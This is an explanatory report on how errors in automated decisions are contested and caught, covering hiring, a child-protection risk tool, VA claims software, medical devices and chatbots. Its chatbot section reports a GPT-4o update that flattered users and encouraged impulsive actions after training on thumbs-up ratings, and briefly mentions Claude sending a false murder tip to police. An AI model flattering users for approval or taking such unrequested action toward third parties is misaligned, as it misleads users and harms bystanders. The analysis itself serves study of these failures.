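Their argument starts from how such a system decides. The employer wants to know whether an applicant would do the job well, but can't observe this in advance. It has a set of facts about her, x, such as her experience and qualifications. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with those facts would do well, and let τ be the lowest probability the employer accepts.

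correct decision, given the facts: invite her if p(x) > τ

actual decision: invite her if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability, and x̃ is the information about her in the employer's records. The actual decision can differ from the correct one because the model or the records are inaccurate. Even the correct decision may turn out badly if the chosen facts leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability from this. Their examples are about loans and exam cheating, so the hiring examples in the table are invented.

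| Level, strongest first | What the applicant can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about her. | She has done the same job well for years, but the form had no place to say so. |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given the facts that the system is supposed to use. | The records give her two years of experience instead of twelve, and with twelve the system would have invited her. |
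| Somewhere contestability | The system makes a wrong decision about her or somebody very similar. | One more month of experience would have got her an interview. |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The system's estimate is off for her or somebody very similar, though perhaps not by enough to change a decision. | Extra experience lowers her score. |

Common explanation methods reach only the two lower levels. The extra month of experience is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a small change that would have altered the result. She may reasonably object that a month shouldn't matter. If she is right, she and the imaginary candidate with the extra month should get the same decision, so the system must be wrong about one of them. But that could be the other candidate, and perhaps neither should get an interview.

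Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. Two of them, a mistake in the records and relevant facts that the system ignored, are in the table. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. If 70 out of 100 such models reject an applicant and 30 invite her, then at least 30 are wrong about her, whatever the right answer is. So there is at least a 30% chance that the employer picked a model that is wrong about her.

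This third kind of evidence seems weaker than the other two. The minimum cannot exceed 50%, and an employer could fairly reply that most of the models agree with its decision. Disagreement among the models is a good reason for a person to look at the application again, but it doesn't show what the decision should be.

An applicant may at first need only to get the decision reviewed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision, and they require only the first for a decision to count as contestable. An explanation can sometimes meet this standard. For example, an applicant who learns that she would have got an interview had she been white has grounds to demand a review. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who set discrimination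 aside and look at factual errors.

Most explanations are less direct. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. It would have helped him to learn that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would also have had to show that his illness had lowered the result and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same result and explanation might not.

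The employer also chooses which explanation to give. It can truthfully tell an applicant that another internship would have got him an interview, and leave out that being white would have too. Checking every possibility is laborious because it means testing characteristics in combination as well as separately. A system might favour white men without otherwise favouring white applicants or men. With two characteristics there are three changes to test, and with five there are 31.

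Both papers therefore propose letting people try a limited number of altered applications on the system. The iTutorGroup applicant reportedly did much the same without permission. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law may already give people a right to this, since it lets them contest certain fully automated decisions. They acknowledge that employers and lenders may object to the cost and to exposing trade secrets.

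### What job seekers want

Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 American job seekers which protections they would prefer. Each person made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly and independently varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether it offered each of four protections. This let them measure how much each feature affected the chance that people chose a system.

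| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews the application again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
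| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

People valued having a human involved about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. They only slightly preferred a human who sees every application to one who sees only those that pass the AI's screening, although the second can't rescue anyone the AI wrongly screened out. The preference was no stronger when the AI made more mistakes.

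The value of an appeal did not depend on the error rate either. This is surprising if people want appeals to correct mistakes, because a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants makes three times as many mistakes as one that wrongly rejects 10%. Cutting the error rate by 20 percentage points was worth 28.5 points, or about 1.4 points per percentage point. By a rough calculation, if people expected an appeal to fix every wrongful rejection, it should be worth about 14 points at the lowest error rate and 43 at the highest. The measured difference in an appeal's value was under three points in either direction, which would make sense only if people expected appeals to fix no more than about a tenth of the mistakes.

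They may have been that pessimistic, since the survey gave no information on how well the appeal worked. They may also have valued the appeal partly for its own sake, as a sign that the employer takes them seriously. Some may have assumed that an employer offering appeals makes fewer mistakes than the stated rate. The study can't separate these explanations. It also presented every protection as free of cost and delay, and its participants came from an online panel that doesn't represent all job seekers.

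The participants also knew each system's error rate, which real applicants don't. They gave the least weight to the bias audit, the only listed protection that doesn't depend on an applicant suspecting an error. This is reasonable for an applicant, because an audit won't get her an interview. But an employer that designed its safeguards around these preferences would offer appeals to people who mostly can't tell whether they have a reason to appeal.

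Employers also can't take a steady flow of applications as a sign that applicants approve of AI in hiring. On a five-point scale, participants rated their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24 on average, and its legitimacy at 2.85. About 8% considered it illegitimate but still intended to apply.

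## Staff who work with the system: benefits, child protection and medicine

A caseworker who uses software to prepare decisions can usually open the file, unlike a rejected job applicant, and after a few hundred cases she knows what a normal result looks like. Staff should therefore catch many errors that the people affected miss, unless automation bias leads them to accept the software's output despite signs that it is wrong.

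Staff can notice an error, override the software in the case in front of them, and report the fault to somebody who can repair the system. An override helps one person, whereas a report also helps the people whose files nobody checked. Overriding without reporting can hide a fault, because the decision comes out right and the claimant has nothing to complain about.

The best field evidence is about whether staff override the system when it is wrong, and it is fairly encouraging. Workers at an American child-protection hotline mostly did not follow wrong risk scores. The evidence on reporting consists of individual cases, several of them from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where faults persisted for months or years after they were reported. No known study compares how often staff report software errors and colleagues' errors, so we don't know whether automation makes staff less likely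 to speak up.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for calls about possible child abuse or neglect. A call worker decides whether to send each case for investigation or close it. Since August 2016, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown the worker a risk score from 1 to 20. Two statistical models use public records to estimate how likely each child is to be the subject of another call and how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home. The worker sees the highest result. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the case also gets a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

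Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been showing wrong scores, mainly because database queries had returned zeros instead of the real figures. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used this fault to test whether workers follow wrong scores. They calculated the score each case should have had and compared it with the one shown. Their data cover 10,946 cases from the tool's first 17 months and 12,680 from before the launch, and the worker had a choice in all of them.

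The workers paid attention to the tool. After the launch, the share of cases they sent for investigation rose from 65% to 77% among those that deserved a flag and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. But when a case deserved a flag and the tool didn't show one, they sent it for investigation about as often as when the flag appeared.

The table compares wrongly scored cases with correctly scored cases that should have received the same score, allowing for the type of allegation, the month and the worker. The figures are odds ratios calculated from the study's regression results. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 1.7 would raise a 50% chance to 63%.

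| What the screen showed | Odds that the worker sent the case for investigation | Odds that an investigated case led to services or a reopened case |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 1.70 | 2.76 |
| Score too low, so the flag was missing | 1.36 | 3.13 |
| Score too high | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Score too high, so a flag appeared wrongly | 2.45 | 0.29 |

Workers investigated more often when the score was too low, though they would have investigated less often if they had simply trusted it. Those investigations were also more likely to find a family that needed help, so the fault did not affect families at random. Families whose scores were too low were in more trouble than their correct scores suggested, and workers may have heard that in the call.

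The last row is the only sign of automation bias. Workers seem to have investigated more cases when a flag appeared by mistake, and fewer of those investigations led to anything. The row is based on just 41 cases, and the effect on workers' decisions was not significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02). The effect is still plausible, because a worker who disagrees with a flag has to persuade a supervisor, whereas one who disagrees with a low score can just send the case for investigation.

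These results show that workers used other information, but not that they knew the scores were wrong. They had heard the call, they could look up the correct figures in the county's records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. Most cases with a missing flag still had fairly high scores, and only a tenth were off by more than five points. A worker who sees 16 instead of 18 has no reason to suspect a broken database query, so she can make the right decision without reporting an error. We can't tell from the decisions whether any worker raised the problem before the county found it.

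Staff can also offset a tool's tendencies without anyone noticing. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that the tool, deciding alone and choosing the same number of cases, would have sent 66% of cases involving a Black child for investigation and 51% of the rest. The workers sent 62% and 53%, the same nine-point gap as before the launch. A manager who looked only at the final decisions would not learn that the tool's own gap was 15 points.

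### Explaining a strange score away

Researchers rarely hear what staff say when they see a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which had just introduced a similar tool. Teams of caseworkers discussed each report of maltreatment, and the county randomly chose which teams saw the score. The transcripts cover 207 reports from 41 meetings.

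The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular risk factors, or that it lacked context. The researchers found only two times when a high score changed a decision, though not every report came with a score. They found no opposition to such tools on principle.

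The caseworkers' criticisms may well be correct, since the tool bases its scores on administrative records. But caseworkers could use the same criticisms to explain almost any surprising score, including one caused by a broken query. A caseworker who believes that the tool always exaggerates old history will probably ignore an odd score and continue the meeting. This is an inference, because the Douglas County study did not involve a known fault. If it is right, caseworkers who are sceptical of a tool protect the family under discussion but are less likely to report a fault.

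A risk score is also hard to prove wrong. In Douglas County, a child with the highest score had a 35% chance of removal from home within two years. Even if every score were accurate, about two in three such children would stay at home, so a caseworker would need to follow hundreds of children, not just one, to show that the scores were wrong.

### Machine advice and expert advice

Automation bias first became a concern in aviation and healthcare, where laboratory studies found that people deferred to automated systems instead of looking for further information. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested whether the same happens in government. Participants in the Netherlands received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told it came from an algorithm, and others were told it came from a human expert.

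In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 members of the public, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A third experiment with 1,345 civil servants had the same result. In the second experiment, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whichever source it came from. The civil servants did not show this bias. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to assess childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that this had made them more alert to discrimination.

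The experiments are good evidence that people do not defer to algorithms more than to experts. They are weaker evidence that people check algorithms properly, because participants who accepted everything from both sources would have produced the same result. Participants also had the conflicting evidence in front of them, whereas in a busy office the greater danger is that nobody opens the file that contains it. Earlier research reviewed by Fogliato and colleagues suggests that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance on software, and both are common in work on veterans' claims.

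### Correcting the file: veterans' disability claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) processes more than 1.5 million claims a year, and one claim can come with thousands of pages of evidence. A tool called Automated Decision Support searches this evidence and summarises it for the employee who decides the claim. According to The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military, the VA now uses the tool for more than 170 diagnostic codes. Sandra Flint, a VA official, told Congress that if the tool misses something, the decision-maker "has the opportunity to go out and get the information" (Government Executive, 2026). The VA is therefore relying on its staff to notice gaps and override the summary.

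Employees do find mistakes. Hogan's (2026) November investigation, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reports employees' accounts of a tool whose errors can delay benefits or lead the VA to deny them. Jason Anderson, who decided claims until May 2025, told The War Horse that Automated Decision Support was "really hit or miss". It made him faster, but he often had to find what it had overlooked or fix an error. In July, Congresswoman Nikki Budzinski said such tools made an examiner feel more like an "unpaid software tester" than a claims examiner, according to FedScoop.

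Employees can describe only the errors they found, so these accounts can't show how many get through, but audits show that some do. In 2023 the VA's Inspector General, an independent watchdog, found that Automated Decision Support had missed relevant information and picked up false evidence, which led to wrong decisions. Fox News reported that the office had reviewed 60 automated claims for high blood pressure and found wrong decisions in more than a quarter. VA officials say that an employee decides every disability claim. If that was true of these 60, employees approved the wrong decisions.

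This looks worse than Allegheny, which may be partly because staff see different information. A hotline worker hears the call before getting a score, while a claims processor gets a summary meant to save her from reading the file. If the summary leaves out a medical record, she may never learn that it exists.

The clearest repair in the veterans' cases followed an outside check of files. The VA improved the tool after the 2023 audit, and the Inspector General accepted its progress last December.

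### What the accuracy figures measure

Each month, a VA specialist reviews three to five randomly chosen claims from every employee who rates them, and a colleague rechecks some of those reviews. In spring 2026, the three-month accuracy rate was about 94% for individual medical issues, against a target of 98%, and 84% for whole claims. The two figures are consistent if a typical claim covers about three issues, since 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 is about 83%.

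Hogan's headline says that errors have soared, but six months earlier the VA reported that accuracy on individual issues had recovered to 94%, after falling from about 97% in spring 2022 to 90% by the end of the Biden administration. These rates combine claims prepared with and without the tool. The department also hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, many of them to handle new claims about toxic exposure, so inexperience could explain much of the drop.

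Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, compared these reviews to police officers investigating themselves. He would prefer to count the appeals that veterans win or that go back for another look. His point about independence is fair, but his alternative would bring back the selection effect seen in health insurance appeals. Outside reviewers could keep the random selection, which is the best feature of the VA's method.

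The reviews also make software faults hard to spot, because they sort errors by employee. Suppose a flaw in the tool spoils one decision in 100, and a specialist checks 48 of an employee's claims a year. The flaw will turn up in that employee's reviews about once every two years, and the specialist may reasonably treat it as the employee's own mistake. Across 1,000 employees, the reviews would contain about 480 of these errors a year, but somebody would have to group them by cause to see that they are related.

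### Grants that no employee sees

Software can grant some veterans' benefits without an employee's involvement. When a veteran dies because of military service, the surviving husband, wife or child can claim a monthly payment. If the claim meets all the rules, software grants it, authorises the money and writes the letter. Otherwise, the claim goes to staff. U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs* quotes VA officials assuring Congress that a trained employee decides "every disability claim", but that assurance does not cover these payments to survivors.

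Claimants and caseworkers are the people most likely to notice an error, but the software never refuses anyone, so claimants have little reason to complain, and no caseworker sees the file. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a random sample of 160 grants, half of them for deaths that high blood pressure had caused or contributed to.

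| Problem | Grants affected, out of 160 |
|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence as required | 160 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation that the manual then required | 159 |
| Letter left out findings in the claimant's favour | 145 |
| VA paid the wrong amount, or paid someone not entitled | 9 |

For most grants, the evidence supported the payment. Based on the nine payment errors, the weighted estimate is that about 5% of the year's roughly 8,100 grants were wrong. Because there were so few cases, the auditors preferred to report a minimum of 2%, and at least $2.7 million in improper payments. The missing findings did not harm the claimant at first, but a survivor might need them years afterwards, because they establish facts, such as the cause of death, that normally bind the department in later decisions.

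The auditors did not check a matching sample of manual decisions, so the results don't show that software does worse than staff. The two may be equally bad at giving the long explanation, since officials admitted that human processors often left it out too. In March 2025, when the auditors presented their early findings, the VA dropped the explanation requirement from the manual for everyone.

An analyst had reported one of these faults in April 2020, a month before the software went into use. The analyst wrote in the VA's defect-tracking system that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The service in charge of survivors' benefits concluded that the decision and the letter together met the legal requirement, and closed the report the same month without changing anything. The auditors disagreed. They found the fault in decisions from 2023 and 2024, and similar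 errors in another 20 decisions from autumn 2025.

In this case somebody noticed the error and reported it through the official channel to the people who could fix it. Those people had written the rules and judged them adequate. The VA still maintains that its automated decisions comply with the law, but it promised to add the dates of evidence and the missing findings to its new software, with a target of October 2026.

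The routine quality checks had little chance of finding these problems. Reviewers use a shorter checklist for automated decisions, which mostly covers whether the software read the documents correctly and reached the right result. The VA defends having a separate checklist because the manual one looks for variation between people, which fixed rules don't have. This is a good reason to check fewer automated decisions, but those checks need the more complete checklist. One review can reveal a fault that every decision shares, but only if the checklist covers it. The department has agreed to revise the shorter checklist.

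### What happens to people who report

A temporary specialist had more success with a report about another VA tool, but lost his job. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes his case, which has not gone to a full hearing. He joined in October 2020 to help shorten the wait for disability decisions. The VA hoped that an AI claims classifier would save three to five days. He found that it gave wrong predictions, and told his supervisor in March 2021. His analysis of 716,000 claims indicated that the tool slowed them by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases.

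He then published a blog post about the problem, with the VA's approval. The VA relaunched the tool with the same classifier, and in May he took the matter to the chief technology officer. In July the VA withdrew the tool because it probably did not reduce waiting times. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending his contract. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that his allegations were serious enough for a whistleblower claim to proceed. The court has not decided why he was dismissed.

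Few claims processors could have made this report. Someone who handles one claim at a time can't see a five-day delay, and most staff can't analyse 716,000 claims. Testing the tool was also part of his job, because he was there to improve the process.

Staff can also face retaliation for trying to correct errors that don't involve an algorithm. PublicSource's *Accuracy isn’t priority as VA battles disability claims backlog* describes Jamie Fox, a VA employee who lost her job for trying to correct a denial based on the false belief that a veteran had never seen combat. She sued. Reports from inside the VA can also succeed. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Whistleblower Disclosure Leads to Improvements in VA Refund Process* (2026) describes one that led to better handling of refunds for hundreds of thousands of veterans. These cases became public because they ended in a lawsuit or an official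 announcement, so they don't show how staff reports usually fare.

### Medical devices and the form for reporting them

Medicine has a more formal reporting system. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and nurses can report problems voluntarily. This works reasonably well for an infusion pump that stops or a wire that breaks, because the people in the room can see what happened.

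A wrong prediction, by contrast, is not necessarily a malfunction. The rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specification or to work as intended, and a diagnostic program may meet its specification while missing some patients. In an invented example, software is supposed to detect 90% of cancers and a hospital scans 50 patients with cancer a year, so five missed cases a year are normal. Then the hospital buys a new scanner, the software detects only 80%, and it misses ten.

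Even if the software has become less accurate, each missed cancer still looks like one of the 10% that everybody expected it to miss. The miss may be discovered months later, at another hospital, and the radiologist who read the scan may get the blame. Someone who counted ten or more misses in a year would have good reason to be suspicious, because that many would occur by chance in only about one year in 40 if the software still worked properly. But the reporting form covers a single event, and nobody filling it in has the count. A low number of reports about an AI device is therefore poor evidence that its predictions are accurate.

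Clinicians do report software problems they can see, but reporting does not always get the problems fixed. The Spokesman-Review covered the VA's new electronic health record, which is not an AI device. After it went live at a hospital in Spokane in 2020, doctors and other users flagged errors that delayed treatment and mixed up medication. The VA still introduced the system at hospitals in other states, where the same problems occurred. By 2023, the VA had linked the system to more than 4,400 cases of harm, including six deaths.

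### Who gains from a report

Suppose that a flaw in a claims tool makes each of 1,000 employees spend ten minutes a week correcting files, and that one of them could report it properly in half an hour. A repair would save the department about 167 hours a week, but only ten minutes of her own time. If she is certain that the report will lead to a repair, she recovers her half-hour after three weeks. If she thinks that only one report in ten does, recovering it takes 30 weeks on average, and she would do better to keep correcting the files herself.

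Production targets make this worse. Budzinski said that the VA routinely punishes staff who miss their targets while giving them unreliable tools. In 2025 the department raised compulsory overtime, when in force, from 20 to 25 hours a month. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, the most senior of the lawyers who draft decisions must now complete an average of four a week instead of three. The VA says that the higher target reflects their ability. Kate Kovarovic, who left the board in January, expects tired lawyers to miss things. Accuracy targets encourage staff to catch errors, but staff can meet them by correcting their own files, so the targets give them no reason to report problems with the tool.

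Overriding the software also carries a personal risk that following it does not. If a hotline worker closes a case with a score of 19 and the child is later hurt, the score is on file. If she sends a family for a needless investigation because of a wrong score, the error is harder to see and easier to excuse. However, research that Fogliato and colleagues cite found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their decisions. The effect probably depends on whether they have to answer for bad decisions or only for departures from the software.

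Staff may also not know who should receive a report. For the survivors' payments, one part of the VA wrote the rules and another wrote the code. An outside supplier may also be involved, as IBM is in Automated Decision Support. An employee who sees a wrong result often can't tell whether the rule, the code or a badly scanned document caused it. Even if her report reaches the right office, that office may decide nothing is wrong, as the survivors' benefits service did in 2020. Senior officials may also ignore it, as they ignored Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt in Australia.

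An agency can find some faults without a report from staff. In Allegheny, the researchers recalculated the scores from the county's own records and compared them with what workers had seen. Running the same comparison every week would let the county catch a query that returns zeros, even if every worker had made the right decision.

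## Chatbots and AI agents: what user feedback catches and misses

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, unlike Allegheny County's risk scores. Developers test each new version on prepared questions, but after launch they rely heavily on users to tell them what is going wrong.

Users are good at reporting failures they can see and dislike. Twice they noticed faults in Claude models that the developer's own tests had missed. They seldom report errors that please them, and in 2025 their ratings helped produce a flattering version of ChatGPT. They also can't report errors that reach only someone else. Nobody complained about a false murder tip that Claude sent to the police in 2026.

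### The signals developers receive

OpenAI tests new versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users before launch. In these *A/B tests*, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two side-by-side answers, and usage patterns, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Anthropic, which makes Claude, also asks users for thumbs-down ratings. Its programming tool, Claude Code, has a command for sending feedback, and the company follows online complaints.

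| Signal | What the developer learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the user liked the answer | Whether the answer was right |
| Choice between two answers | Which one the user preferred at the time | Faults that both answers share |
| Usage patterns | How much people use the product | Whether it did them any good |
| Bug report | What the user thinks went wrong, often with an example | Faults that the user did not recognise |
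| Public complaint | That something bothers people | Often the conversation itself |

Apart from usage patterns, all of these come from people who chose to respond. Neither OpenAI's account nor Anthropic's reports on faults in Claude give the share of conversations that users rate or report. Without that share, a developer's total of thumbs-down ratings is as hard to interpret as a benefit agency's total of appeals. But if the share of users who respond stays about the same from week to week, a jump in complaints points to a new fault, even if nobody knows the share itself.

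Negative ratings are also more informative than positive ones. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people often can't judge the answers to questions they ask, so they may give a thumbs-up to an answer with errors.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

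Part of the cause was how OpenAI had trained the model. During this stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a new score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI initially judged that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user could sometimes make the flattery worse.

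User feedback counted again in the A/B test before the launch, where the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A model that has learned to earn approval tends to do well in a test that measures approval, so the A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy.

OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to noticing the sycophancy. Some said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that nobody had explicitly told them to look for it.

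OpenAI had good figures for the update, but its testers felt a vague unease. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. That decision is easier to criticise in hindsight than it was to avoid, because the testers could not say exactly what was wrong, unlike the VA analyst who reported a fault in the survivors' payments. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with an odd model, and that relying on such impressions feels risky.

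Users soon complained that the model had become too flattering, although OpenAI had not announced the update and had expected them to find it subtle. The company finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

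OpenAI does not say how much of the weekend's evidence came from ratings and how much from public complaints. The complaints probably mattered more, since users' ratings had been favourable shortly before.

The public may have objected to a model that the test users had liked partly because people rate one answer at a time. A user who hears that her business plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up. After hearing the same about her next five plans, she knows that the praise is worthless, but her earlier ratings still count in the model's favour. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), supports this explanation. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

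The number of users may also have made a difference. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time. Suppose one user in 100,000 dislikes a new version enough to complain in public. A test with 50,000 users would then produce no complaints more often than not, and a full launch would produce about 5,000. Public complaints from a small, annoyed minority can get attention even though that minority barely changes an average rating.

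This is a limited success for outside complaints. The flattery was obvious, it reached everybody within two days, and OpenAI could undo it by restoring the old version. A model only slightly more flattering than the old one might have kept its good ratings without provoking any complaints.

### Faults that users noticed before the tests did

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three separate faults in the systems that run the models:

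- From 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts, and these gave worse answers.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

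The first fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, which misrouted many more requests. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

An invented example shows why the early reports were hard to interpret. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to one normal answer in 1,000 and to one degraded answer in 100. The table applies these rates to the shares Anthropic reported.

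| Share of answers degraded | Thumbs-down ratings per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 0.8% | 107 |
| 16% | 244 |

A 7% rise could easily be lost in the normal variation in user feedback, even though users are ten times as likely to object to a degraded answer as to a normal one. A rise to 244 would be obvious. Anthropic likewise found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and opened an investigation in late August because they persisted and became more frequent.

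The reports also seemed to contradict one another. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The runs probably led to more reports, because they are easier to notice than a single bad answer. Three faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms, so together the reports looked like random deterioration.

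Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too much on tests with noisy results. It also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately suspect that day's routine traffic change.

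Users first alerted Anthropic to the problem, and their examples, along with the patterns across different uses, also helped engineers separate the faults. After Anthropic reversed the faulty word-choice code for one model, Haiku 3.5, it noticed complaints about another, Opus 3, that fitted the same fault, and made the same correction there. Reports also gave engineers errors they could examine. Anthropic's privacy rules otherwise limit their access to conversations, particularly those that users have not sent in as feedback.

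Users could not identify the cause. Anthropic stated that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or the time of day, which suggests that some people suspected it did. In terms of naming and blaming, they had named the problem correctly but may have blamed the wrong thing. This mattered less than it does in a benefits appeal, because a user does not have to prove the cause to get a fault repaired, but it left the engineers to do all of the diagnosis. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), lists it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

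### The same problem in 2026

Much of this happened again the following spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used Claude Code and what they used it for. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three separate causes.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed | Why Anthropic did not stop it earlier |
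|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reasons for less time by default | 4 March to 7 April | It seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| A bug repeatedly deletes Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices | It occurred only after a session had been idle for over an hour |
| Claude gets an instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Its code got worse | Several weeks of tests had found no decline |

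The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to do their daily work with exactly the version that customers have. Staff who use a different version are unlikely to notice the faults that customers encounter.

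Anthropic deliberately shortened the default reasoning time and told users about it in the product. No test could settle whether people would rather have a quick answer or a better one. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and it reversed the decision only after more customers objected. Anyone who looked only at usage patterns might have concluded that users were happy with the new default.

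Anthropic thanks the users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples, and says they "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". This is fair, although the final evidence against one of the causes, an instruction telling Claude to write less, came from a test. The complaints led engineers to run a wider set of tests, in which they removed lines of Claude's instructions one at a time. One test showed that the instruction to write less caused a 3% drop in performance, and they withdrew it immediately. Few users could have identified such a small drop from their own work.

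Programmers are unusually well placed to notice and report faults in Claude, because they can run the code it writes to see whether it works, they use it for hours a day, and they know how to describe a fault. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement may have no similar way to check the answer. How quickly programmers noticed these faults is therefore weak evidence of how quickly users would notice bad medical advice. The published accounts are also a selective sample, because Anthropic investigated these faults in response to complaints. A fault that made answers worse without annoying anyone would not have led to a published report.

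### Situations that no test covers

The idle-session bug illustrates the best argument for user feedback. To catch it, a test would have had to start a session, leave it idle for more than an hour, and then continue long enough for the missing reasoning to cause trouble. Users did this in the normal course of their work, for example by resuming a session after lunch.

The same argument applies to rare faults in general. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 100,000. A test with 1,000 prepared conversations has about a 1% chance of including one that goes wrong. A chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day will produce 1,000 bad ones, and if one affected user in 100 reports the problem, the developer gets ten reports a day, though they may be hard to find among thousands of unrelated complaints.

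Real use also shows developers what people want from a product, and they can't write tests for a use they don't know about. OpenAI writes that one of its main lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

This argument has limits, because users found sycophancy that OpenAI could have tested for before the launch. The company already had researchers working on related questions, such as emotional reliance. It later promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give direct feedback, which should produce fuller descriptions than a thumbs-up.

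### Conversations that users like

Some harmful conversations get better ratings than ordinary ones. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations in which Claude might weaken a person's own judgement. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which gave them access to a very large number of real conversations. They looked for three kinds of risk:

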